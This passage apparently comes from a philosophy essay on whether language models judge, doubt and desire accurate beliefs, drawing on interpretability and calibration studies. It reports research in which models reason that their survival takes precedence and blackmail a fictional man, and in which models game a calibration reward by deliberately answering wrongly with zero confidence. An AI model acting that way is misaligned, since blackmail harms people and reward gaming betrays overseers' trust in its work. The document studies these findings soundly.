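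*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studies a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning in 250 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The opponent had a fixed strategy that the prompt didn't reveal. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked who the opponent was and what the model would do next, and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how much each deletion changed the model's predictions of the later sentences.

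In one round, the model first wrote that its opponent had cooperated almost every time. It then wrote "Wait", reread the record several times and concluded that the opponent always cooperated. About five sentences later, it switched to defecting. Deleting the early sentence about the opponent's pattern changed the predictions for the sentences where the model settled on its view. Across all the games, the model's view of the opponent tended to change before its choice of move did.

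Revising a judgement did not always improve it. One opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's move from the previous round. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, it had earlier identified the opponent correctly and then changed its mind.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) gives an example of a doubt affecting later reasoning. A model was working out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers from 1 to 488, and wrote, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." The researchers compared continuations that kept this sentence with continuations that replaced it, and found that it measurably influenced five later sentences, although the model still got the answer wrong.

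Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning is a weak test of its influence if the model then writes the same thought again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerated the reasoning until the thought no longer appeared. They used a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair, and collected from each of four models twenty pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. Some contained declarations such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail or any of the alternatives. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.001 to 0.003. Removing sentences that set out a plan changed the model's choices more.

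The declarations are about what to do, so they are not epistemic judgements. They are still a reason not to assume that a model acts on the judgements it states, because this model said what should come first and saying so made almost no difference to what it did.

A failed edit can also lead researchers to underestimate the effect of a model's own doubts. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar reactions into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences had little effect, but sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A researcher's "I should doubt this" may therefore have little effect because it fits badly with the surrounding text, even if a doubt the model generated itself would have changed the outcome.

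Doubts about answers do seem to have some effect on what a model writes next. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 32 billion parameters. When a model was about to finish a maths or science question, they replaced the sentence giving the answer with a hedged version. The probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or something similar rose by about 30% in each model.

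But a hedge isn't quite a judgement about what one ought to believe. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classifies a sentence in written reasoning as expressing uncertainty if it acknowledges doubts or gaps without setting out a concrete next step. "I'm not sure" fits that definition, while "I should lower my estimate" sets out a next step. None of these experiments tests sentences of the second kind separately, so they don't show whether the "should" adds anything to the doubt.

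### States that come before doubt

Researchers say that a model backtracks when it drops a line of reasoning or goes back to check an answer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that control this behaviour in models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors to the activations increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, and subtracting them reduced both. However, a vector computed at the moment of backtracking might only make the word "wait" more likely.

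In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a vector from activations 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Adding it to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model made the model backtrack, even though the vector did not directly favour words like "wait".

The researchers also computed a very similar vector from Llama-3.1-8B, which developers had trained further to make the reasoning model, but neither vector made Llama-3.1-8B backtrack. Training for reasoning apparently gave a new effect to a state that the model already had. The state is only part of the mechanism, since the state and backtracking each sometimes occurred without the other. The researchers studied only one reasoning model.

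Cheng and colleagues used confidence to investigate what such a state represents. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed the average difference between the activations for high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the model's activations just after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42.

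A vector computed from the difference between final answers and earlier proposals also controlled backtracking, but it moved the confidence ratings by only 0.6 to 1.2 points in total, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence vector. This suggests that the confidence vector affects something that both the ratings and the backtracking depend on, and makes it less likely that the vector only controls whether the model writes "wait".

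The internal state also influenced backtracking more than the wording did. When a model was about to backtrack, rewriting its answer as a confident statement changed the probability of a backtracking word by between −6% and +1%. Adding the confidence vector at full strength cut that probability by 48% to 71%. But appending a confident sentence did more than the vector to make the models finish reasoning soon.

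When a language model backtracks, it is usually rechecking an answer rather than revising a belief. In 84% to 89% of the reasoning that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed another. "Wait" mostly introduced another check that left the answer unchanged. Lowering the model's confidence partway through led to 4.75 more proposals on average, and raising it led to 4.18 fewer. We would expect this from a doubt that prompts inquiry, but the biologist's judgement was also supposed to change what she believed.

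Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't show how much a model relies on this direction when it isn't being steered. In two of their models, the unsteered strength of the confidence signal correlated with whether the model stuck to its answer, but in the third it did not. Models sometimes stopped while still unsure, writing that they had already spent a long time on the problem.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a different response to doubt, declining to answer. They first measured how confident GPT-4o was in its answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. The model abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence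 was about 77%.

To test for causation, they steered Google's Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed its confidence down as far as they could and on 7.0% when they pushed it up. Changes in the model's confidence in the options accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and a change in how it acted at a given level of confidence accounted for about a quarter. The result is perhaps a little less striking than it looks, because the steering vector came from contrasting cases in which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases in which it didn't. The vector may therefore partly encode an inclination to abstain.

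Low confidence in an answer is a low credence, not a judgement about that credence. The best hint of such a judgement comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who showed models their own answers and asked them to rate their confidence. In all four models they analysed, these ratings helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for the answer probabilities. The ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their link to abstention suggests some assessment beyond the first-order credence, though the ratings could also be a second, noisier reading of the same information.

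### The norm a model states and the one it follows

One could test the general norm by asking a model how it ought to revise an estimate and then watching it revise one. Each available experiment covers only part of this. Kumaran and colleagues supplied the norm themselves, telling models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. The models abstained more as the percentage rose, and their abstentions also depended on their own confidence.

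With Gemma, however, the original wording barely worked. The model abstained on under 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers generated twenty paraphrases, and with thirteen of them the model abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. Every version expressed the same norm, and someone who had accepted that norm would not need a particular wording to follow it. Following an instruction of this kind is therefore poor evidence of endorsing a norm.

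Other experiments show what models do without any instruction. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence in their answers and that conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses, contrary to Bayesian assumptions. If the same models also produce statements that irrelevant facts ought to make no difference, their behaviour contradicts those statements.

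Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, cites a finding by Jiawei Wang and others that models do not act on the confidence they express when choosing whether to answer, even when the penalty for errors is so high that declining would be better. This result and that of Kumaran and colleagues could both be right, though they seem to conflict, because a model might abstain more often when it is unsure and still fail to become more cautious when the penalty for errors rises.

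### Keeping a belief one judges unjustified

Agolli discusses epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one's evidence doesn't justify it. The model in the river case would be akratic if it judged the report worthless but still believed that the river was probably polluted. Agolli requires the belief to serve as a premise in the model's further reasoning, and the judgement to affect how the model qualifies its conclusions and whether it asks for verification. Two conflicting outputs are not enough, since different questions may draw out different text.

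He also proposes an experiment in which researchers would alter a model's internal confidence, leave a critic's warning unchanged, and check whether the model's readiness to keep its conclusion changes while its assessment of that conclusion stays the same. Then they would alter the critic's track record, leave the internal confidence unchanged, and check whether the assessment changes while the readiness stays the same. Finding both patterns would be good evidence of two attitudes with separate causes.

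Agolli argues that an akratic model may be doing the right thing, even though it seems to have failed to correct itself. Suppose a reliable critic has warned against each of a thousand conclusions, of which 900 came from bad reasoning and 100 from sound reasoning. A model gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each bad one it keeps. It scores 0 if it gives them all up and −800 if it keeps them all.

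Now suppose the model has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 bad ones. If it keeps only the conclusions that come with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. But the part of the model that judges whether its conclusions are justified may have no access to the signal. That part would then agree with the critic every time, and the model would do best by keeping the 140 conclusions that come with the signal, even though it judges them unjustified.

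This is possible but has not been shown. There is limited evidence that models contain information their self-assessments miss. Agolli cites work by Hadas Orgad and others in which a probe separated a model's correct answers from its errors with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own assessment scored 0.74. These scores concern only whether the answers were correct, and Agolli says no study has measured whether the reasoning was sound.

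The argument also matters for interpreting experiments, because a judgement can change what a model does without changing its estimate. In a fuller version of the example, the self-assessment has some independent evidence behind it, and the model does best by keeping the disputed conclusions but checking them before reporting them. A researcher who looked only at the final estimate would wrongly conclude that the judgement had no effect.

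### Four explanations of the same odds

In the river case, the laboratory report had moved the model from even odds to a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. If the report is worthless, the odds should return to even. The model's answer is therefore correct, but it would be correct under any of the following explanations.

| Explanation | What happens between the judgement and the odds | What else one would expect |
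|---|---|---|
| Strict motivation | The judgement gives the model an aim of lowering its estimate | If something keeps the old figure in place, the model tries another way to correct it |
| Loose motivation | The judgement tends to lower the estimate without any such aim | The strength of the tendency can vary even when the model is equally sure of the judgement |
| The cognitivist's inference | The model concludes from what it ought to believe how likely pollution is | The size of the change depends on the content of the judgement and on the model's other beliefs |
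| Imitation | The model continues the text as people usually would | The odds follow the usual pattern even where it gives the wrong result |

Suppose the user says there is only a 50% chance that the mix-up affected this sample. The right probability is then halfway between 0.5 and 0.7:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

The odds should be 3 to 2. If the user adds that a second laboratory independently got the same result, the odds in favour of pollution should hardly fall, and might rise. A model that gets such cases right is responding to the content of the judgement, as it would in making an inference.

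A variation on the case helps to detect imitation. The model's probability estimate starts at 0.8, and a reassuring laboratory report lowers it to 0.7. If the user then discredits the report, the estimate should go back up to 0.8. People often sound less confident after discovering that their evidence was bad, so a model that had only learned this pattern might lower its estimate instead. Capable models may well pass this test. If a model passed a wide range of such tests, it would be hard to say what its supposed imitation of inference lacked, at least for someone who thinks inferring is a matter of which states cause which.

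The researcher should also remove the written judgement but leave the news about the bottles. If the odds still become even, the written judgement was not needed, though an unwritten one might have caused the change. If the model wrote "I should go back to 0.5", removing that sentence also removes a number the model could have copied, so the test works better with a judgement that mentions no number.

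As for strict motivation, suppose the model is filling in a spreadsheet and the cell containing its estimate, 0.7, is locked. A model that aims to correct the estimate might ask the user to unlock the cell, or might add a note beside it. This would be evidence of an aim, but correcting a spreadsheet is an action, which could come from wanting the user to have an accurate figure. It wouldn't show that the model had been motivated to *believe* anything.

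### What a causal link leaves open

Researchers might find the internal state behind "I should lower my estimate", and find that strengthening it lowers the odds on pollution while suppressing it keeps them at 7 to 3. This would be a better result than any described so far. It would show that the judgement affects the estimate, but not whether the judgement is a belief or a desire-like state. Expressivists and cognitivists both predict this result, because either kind of state can change an estimate.

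Chalmers points out that a system can represent the same content as a belief, a goal or a supposition, so knowing what the state represents would not settle the question either. A pattern that encodes "the estimate is lower" could be a record of a change already made, a target, or part of working out what would follow if the estimate were lower.

Another difficulty with steering is that adding a vector to a model's activations is more like hitting Kearl's Ham with the hammer than showing him the 99 black balls. The hammer blow made Ham confident about the last ball without his inferring anything. Researchers can use steering to find out that a state is connected to the estimate, but they have to observe the model undisturbed to find out whether it normally reaches its estimates by that route for good reasons.

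Nobody knows whether Ward and colleagues' vector captures something like recognizing a possible mistake. If it does, the original Llama model had the recognition without being moved by it, and further training supplied the response. That would look like a belief plus a separate disposition, which may seem to favour cognitivism. An expressivist could reply that a state isn't a judgement until it can move the system, so training turned a mere representation into a judgement.

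A useful experiment would separate a model's confidence in its judgement from how strongly that judgement affects it. It could follow Kumaran and colleagues, who distinguished changes in confidence from changes in how a model acts on a given confidence. The experimenters could measure a model's credence that it ought to lower its estimate, then look for an intervention that changes how far the estimate falls without changing that credence or the model's assessment of the evidence.

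Even this might only show that the model's rule of inference had changed. The case for a desire-like state would be much stronger if the same intervention made the model lower the estimate further, correct old notes that relied on it and give up something else it was pursuing to do so. We would expect this combination from a desire to correct the estimate, but not from a changed inference rule. Researchers would still have to check that the intervention hadn't strengthened a separate desire for accuracy instead.

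### Whether motivation requires intentions

Strict motivation, as Boult and Köhler define it, requires an intention, so a language model without intentions could not have it. Some people will think these experiments are unnecessary for that reason, but it is less obvious than it may seem that models lack intentions. According to Williams, a philosopher whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, intentions characteristically bring the world into line with their content, commit their holder to a course of action and fit into larger plans. They can also be abstract or concern the distant future.

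Williams looks for the features of intention in two kinds of internal state, function vectors and output features. Function vectors represent a task the model has picked up from a few examples and cause the model to carry it out. Output features directly affect which token comes next, and researchers have traced some of them in models writing rhyming couplets. Williams concludes that the evidence supports some of the features of intention but not all. A confident "no" would therefore be premature, particularly for systems that keep a list of tasks and work through it.

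Having intentions would not make a model able to believe at will. A model can write "I will treat the chance of pollution as 0.5", and because the sentence becomes part of its input, its later answers may change. This may be only acceptance, like the engineer's attitude to her cable, rather than belief at will, which no human being can manage. One test is to ask a question that depends on the pollution without mentioning it, such as whether to let a dog swim in the river. If the answer still reflects the earlier figure of 0.7, the model has accepted 0.5 without changing its belief.

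If models have no intentions, loose motivation and inference remain as possibilities. Loose motivation is harder to test. In people, we have clear examples of both loose motivation (the biologist's change of mind) and mere causation (the trauma victim's shaking). We have no such examples in models to help us decide which kind of link we have found. We can test for inference without settling that question, by changing the content of the judgement about the bottles and checking whether the odds change to match.

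## Whether training for accuracy gives a system a desire for true belief

Suppose a ferry company trains a model to forecast each evening whether the next morning's boat will sail. After each outcome, a program scores the forecast and adjusts the model's parameters to improve its score on similar evenings. After a few thousand mornings, the model's probabilities follow the wind readings closely. Training for accuracy explains why the model responds to evidence, but it doesn't settle whether it wants its forecasts to be true.

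### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most obvious rule, which gives a forecaster whatever probability she assigned to what happened, encourages exaggeration. Suppose a boat has a 0.7 chance of sailing. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.7 if the boat sails and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A forecast of 1 averages 0.7.

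A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Log scores are never above zero, and higher is better. If p is the true probability that the boat will sail and q is the forecast, the expected log score is:

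p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

To find the best forecast, we can work out how fast this changes as q rises:

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator of the last fraction is always positive, so the expected score rises while q is below p, peaks when q equals p, and falls once q is above p. If p is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores about −0.61 on average, a forecast of 0.5 about −0.69, and a forecast of 0.9 about −0.76.

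### How the score leads to updating

In pre-training, developers score a language model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This score favours models that behave as if they applied Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule in. For example, a network might be trained on many records of coin tosses, each from a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half of the records begin with a head and a third begin with two heads, so two-thirds of those that begin with a head continue with another. After one head, the network scores best by giving heads a probability of 2/3, which is what the Bayesian formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives for k heads in n tosses. Both the training data and the score depend only on the tosses, and the network is never given the coins' biases.

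*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) makes this argument in a general form, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) states the result as a formula. Let τ stand for a possible source of the sequence, such as a coin with a particular bias. A fully trained predictor gives the next item a probability of about:

Σ P(τ | items so far) × P(next item | items so far, τ)

The network averages what the different sources would predict, weighting each source by its probability given the evidence. It does this by in-context updating, as *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) explains.

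The result assumes that the network can represent the best predictor and that training finds it. A trained network may also have learned a different prior from the one its developers used to generate the data, and *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) proposes a way to identify that prior. Ordinary text is much more varied than coin tosses, so it isn't surprising that the models Li and colleagues tested followed Bayes' rule unevenly.

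### Why someone who values accuracy should conditionalize

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, derive the updating rule, conditionalization, from the value of accuracy. Suppose the woman who is about to look at the restaurant decides in advance what credence to adopt if the lights are on and what to adopt if they are off. Conditionalization would take her from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. By her present credences, that plan has an expected log score of about −0.50, compared with −0.69 for ignoring the lights and staying at 0.5, and −0.64 for overreacting by moving to 0.95 or 0.05.

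Greaves and Wallace proved the general result that if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the plans with the highest expected accuracy are exactly the ones that conditionalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the conditions. The theorem compares only plans that prescribe the same credences wherever the evidence is the same, which excludes the plan of being certain that the restaurant is open if and only if it is open. The planner must also know in advance a list of things she might learn, exactly one of which is true, and be sure that she will learn the true one.

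Schoenfield (2017) shows in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that these conditions can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a neighbour might report that the restaurant is open, or that the restaurant and the bakery are both open. The reports aren't mutually exclusive, since the longer one includes the shorter. If the neighbour would have mentioned an open bakery, hearing only about the restaurant is evidence that the bakery is closed. The plan with the highest expected accuracy is therefore to conditionalize on the fact that one learned only that the restaurant is open.

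The theorem also assumes that people ought to maximize expected accuracy. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow found that a planner who is cautious about risk should follow a different rule. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew don't use expectations in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*. They show that if someone's plan violates conditionalization, another pair of prior and plan would have had a better total accuracy score, whatever turned out to be true.

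All these arguments give a reason to conditionalize only to someone who already values accuracy.

### Whose aim accuracy is

The ferry company's developers want accurate forecasts. The training algorithm raises the model's score by following a fixed recipe for adjusting parameters, much as natural selection produces sharp-eyed hawks without wanting them. Scoring has usually stopped by the time the company uses the trained model to make forecasts, and the model doesn't have to represent the score to retain the effects of training.

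A system trained by reward may also come to pursue something other than the reward. A forum post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, compares one kind of reinforcement learning system to an agent with desires and a demon that manipulates them. The demon could be trying to raise accuracy while the agent comes to desire whatever went along with high scores, such as cautious wording. The agent would then be accurate only as long as cautious wording and accuracy went together.

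When a chatbot writes "I want to get this right", the wish may belong to the helpful character it plays, just as a flat-earther's opinions belong to the character and not to the actor playing him. Or the wish may belong to the people whose writing the model learned from. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit information without creating new content. Models do write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text. They think the view faces a separate challenge from cases where models use new names to refer to new things.

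If the aim of having true beliefs belongs to a character the model plays, it should change when the character does. A researcher could test this by asking the same model to play a careful archivist and then a careless salesman, and checking whether it still tries to find out the facts as the salesman when only its private calculations depend on them.

### What theories of desire require

On Robert Stalnaker's version of the dispositional theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this theory to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording observations, plans and goals. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville, and one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.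 The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent was disposed to bring about a successful party, and that language agents can have desires on every viable dispositional theory.

By the same reasoning, an agent could want to know something. If its file included the goal of finding out who broke the town's clock, and it questioned witnesses and compared their stories, it would meet Stalnaker's condition about as well as the party planner does. But this desire would come from a sentence in the file, not from training for accuracy. Deleting that sentence might remove the desire without making the model's probabilities any less accurate.

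Stalnaker's definition counts anyone with beliefs as wanting true beliefs in general, however she behaves, because if all her beliefs were true, she would have true beliefs whatever she did. The definition works better for an open question. A human forecaster wants to be right about tomorrow's boat if she is disposed to do what would get her the answer, supposing she is right about things like when the harbourmaster answers his phone. The ferry model does not meet this condition, because although it reliably turns wind readings into good probabilities, it does not act on any belief about how to get better ones.

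Interpretationism gives a similar result. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) applies a version of it by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view AI systems as agents. We can explain everything the ferry model does by saying that the company trained it to match the sailing records. We would have a reason to add that the model wants to be right only if that helped us predict something more.

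Timothy Schroeder's theory connects desire with reward, but on this theory training for accuracy doesn't by itself give the ferry model a desire for accuracy. Roughly, someone desires an outcome if representing that outcome contributes to the reward signal from which she learns. The ferry model learns from a signal that depends on accuracy, but the scoring program produces that signal by comparing forecasts with sailing records, and the model needn't represent its forecast as accurate for that to happen. One could count the model and the scoring program as a single system, but the signal stops when training stops, so that system would want accuracy only during training.

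Hedonic theories define desire as a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be the case. If AI systems can't be conscious, training can't give them desires in this sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act from duty without any pleasure and still have wanted to do so. The objection seems to apply to the desire for truth as well, since an auditor may want the accounts to be correct but not enjoy finding that they are.

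### Whether learning from rewards produces an agent

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples of correct outputs. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency by criteria Butlin takes from Fred Dretske. But in reinforcement learning, what a system learns also depends on how each output affects what comes next. A chess program can learn to sacrifice a bishop because of the position the sacrifice leads to. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value. Course slides from Sorbonne Université on his later work add that the goal-directed behaviour can't come entirely from what the designers knew and must involve interactions with several steps.

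Pre-training doesn't meet this standard, because the model's prediction of the next token doesn't affect the text it receives afterwards. The ferry model doesn't meet it either, because its forecasts don't change the weather.

The condition about several steps is important, because a reward can do exactly the same work as supervised learning. Suppose the ferry model picks "sail" or "cancel" at random, using its own probabilities. It receives 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it had given to that pick. Write pₐ for the probability of option a, cₐ for 1 or 0 depending on whether the option is right, and ∇ for the change in parameters that most increases a quantity. The standard reinforcement learning method then adjusts the parameters, on average, by:

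Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (cₐ − pₐ)²

The last sum is the Brier score. As *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out, rewarding the picks therefore has the same average effect as training directly on half the Brier score. *SanSi* (2026) compares a reward of this sort with supervised training, using three runs of each. Accuracy was similar, at 71.6% to 71.7% with the reward and 71.3% to 72.6% without it, though the rewarded models' probabilities were slightly more reliable. It would be odd if only one of two such similar systems wanted to be accurate.

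A model that reasons in writing is a better candidate for having a desire for true belief. The text it writes becomes part of its input, so checking an early step can improve its later answer, and reinforcement learning can favour checking for that reason. By Butlin's criterion, this kind of training might produce an agent. Whether the agent pursued accuracy would still depend partly on what developers reward.

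### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models on questions with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This tends to make models overconfident, because a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know" and admitting to a guess earns no extra reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked models to state their confidence along with each answer and changed the reward. If q is the stated confidence, the new reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the old reward minus the Brier score. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then:

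p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often couldn't be sure of its answer. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right. The average gap was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the new one, and accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the original model's gap was 0.40. Training with the ordinary reward widened it to 0.46, while training with the new reward narrowed it to 0.21.

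Later work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), has extended the idea by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it attaches to the answer.

### High scores for wrong answers

An experiment that changed the reward only slightly gives the best evidence of what these models learn to pursue. If developers drop the reward for right answers and keep only the Brier score, a model that tries to answer a question, with a 0.7 chance of success, and honestly reports that confidence has an expected reward of −0.21 (−0.7 × 0.3). But a model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong and states a confidence of 0 gets the highest possible reward, which is 0.

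Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to do this. They trained small models with several reward schemes and call the behaviour confidence reward hacking. These are the shares of right answers that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave on a set of questions like those Damani and colleagues used:

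| Reward during training | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers, minus the Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier score in the reward makes an honest attempt worth p(2p − 1) on average, where p is the probability of answering correctly. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model can score higher on difficult questions by failing on purpose. Accuracy fell most steeply on those questions, and some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward had almost no effect on one set of maths questions but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so the strength of a bad incentive's effect can vary.

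The model that always answers wrongly is extremely accurate in how much credence it gives its own answers, since it gives them none and none of them is true. But it has no tendency to find out the right answer. A detective who wants to know who committed a crime would not be satisfied with naming an obviously innocent man and being quite sure he was innocent. William James distinguished seeking truth from avoiding error, and a person who cared only about avoiding error could do very well by never holding an opinion about anything difficult.

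This is strong evidence that training on a proper score alone doesn't create a desire for truth in the detective's sense. It doesn't show that the model wants a high score either. Training selected for parameters that produced high-scoring text, which could happen without the model representing the score. A smaller finding by Tan and colleagues is further evidence against such a desire for truth. Among reward schemes that give no incentive to answer wrongly, those with lighter penalties for overconfidence tended to produce more confident models. The models' errors therefore depended on the exact shape of the reward, though a person who wants the truth may also respond to the penalties for her mistakes.

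Rewarding self-correction carries a similar risk. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct final answer and a bonus of half a point for repairing a wrong first attempt. A model that knows the answer then earns 1 point by giving it immediately, but 1.5 by making a deliberate mistake and fixing it. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this problem, but the model may then learn to get the answer right at once and never correct itself. In either case, the number of visible corrections is a poor measure of how much a model cares about being right.

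### Protecting accuracy by new means

The same desire leads to different actions in different circumstances. Suppose the wind gauge ices over and reports calm air during a gale. The ferry model would keep forecasting all winter that the boat will sail, like a thermostat with a faulty sensor. A human forecaster who wants to be right would notice the trees bending, distrust the gauge and send someone to chip off the ice. If she heard that a colleague was about to overwrite her weather records with invented figures, she would keep a copy.

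The calibration experiments don't test whether a model has a desire for true belief. Damani and colleagues showed that a model's improved calibration carries over to new questions, but the model could still be accurate in only one way, by writing down a suitable number. They suggest three explanations: that reasoning about uncertainty helps in general, that the model had to keep adjusting its confidence as its skills improved during training, or that it could judge its solution using what it had represented while solving the problem. None of these requires a desire. The gap is also much larger on unfamiliar questions (0.21) than on familiar ones (0.03), so even the habit of stating suitable confidence is only partly stable.

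A suitable experiment would give a calibrated model some tools and a faulty gauge, then ask it for a forecast without mentioning instrument checks. If the model asked for an inspection, the researchers would need to compare it with a version trained only to give right answers and with one that had received neither kind of training. Otherwise the request might only reflect the many stories in its training text in which sensible people check their instruments. The inspection would also have to use up something the model needed, such as time for another task. If only the calibrated model still asked for the inspection, and did so in situations as different as an iced-up gauge and a corrupted file, training for accuracy would have produced something that behaves very much like a desire.

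Researchers should also distinguish a desire for accuracy from a desire for approval, since developers often reward models for pleasing users. They might let the model correct a private record that no user or scoring program will ever read, which a model that wanted only praise would have no reason to do.

### Whether a tendency towards accuracy could be enough

One argument against attributing a desire is that we can explain much without one. The ferry model raises its probability when the wind drops because training changed the parameters of earlier versions that didn't. Adding a desire to this explanation would not improve any prediction. Many human changes of mind can also be explained without a desire. A woman who hears rain on the roof comes to believe that it is raining, whether or not she cares about the weather.

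Explaining where a tendency came from doesn't show that it isn't a desire. Natural selection explains why people get hungry, and they still want food. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) criticize a common argument that moves from a description of how language models work to the claim that they are "just" that. A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed linen and cotton, but it is not *just* linen and cotton. In the same way, a system trained to minimize a score could also want something. This reply removes a bad argument against desires in models, but Cappelen and Dever would need other observations to show that models have them.

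On the dispositional view, a model would desire true belief if it had a stable and flexible tendency to get things right, using whatever means it believed would work. It wouldn't matter that the tendency came from training or that the model felt nothing. That seems right to me only if the tendency really is flexible, and experiments so far have mostly measured fixed kinds of output. Goldstein and Levinstein found more encouraging evidence in game-like settings that language models have robust dispositions to act, but they considered it inconclusive.

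Others would deny that even a very flexible system wants the truth unless it has something at stake. *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, suggests that complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler ones. Systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, seem to have no "skin in the game", and perhaps language models don't either. A stake in the particular question can't be necessary, since a historian may badly want to know who wrote an anonymous letter although nothing in her life depends on it. But her curiosity could still have developed from simpler desires, such as a child's wish to explore. If wanting the truth requires such a basis, a model might check the gauge and rescue the records, give up something to do both, and still not want the truth, because its behaviour would not rest on simpler desires. Dispositionalists would say that this model does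 want the truth, and no further test of its behaviour would settle the disagreement.

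## Curiosity, doubt and the search for information

A woman hears scratching in her attic at night. She could stay in bed and adjust her credence that it is squirrels with each new sound, but she gets up and takes a torch to the attic. Wanting to find out is the least disputed motive for changing one's beliefs, and hardly anyone would deny that she has it, since she gives up sleep to look. Philosophers disagree about what the motive consists of.

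### Doubt as an irritation

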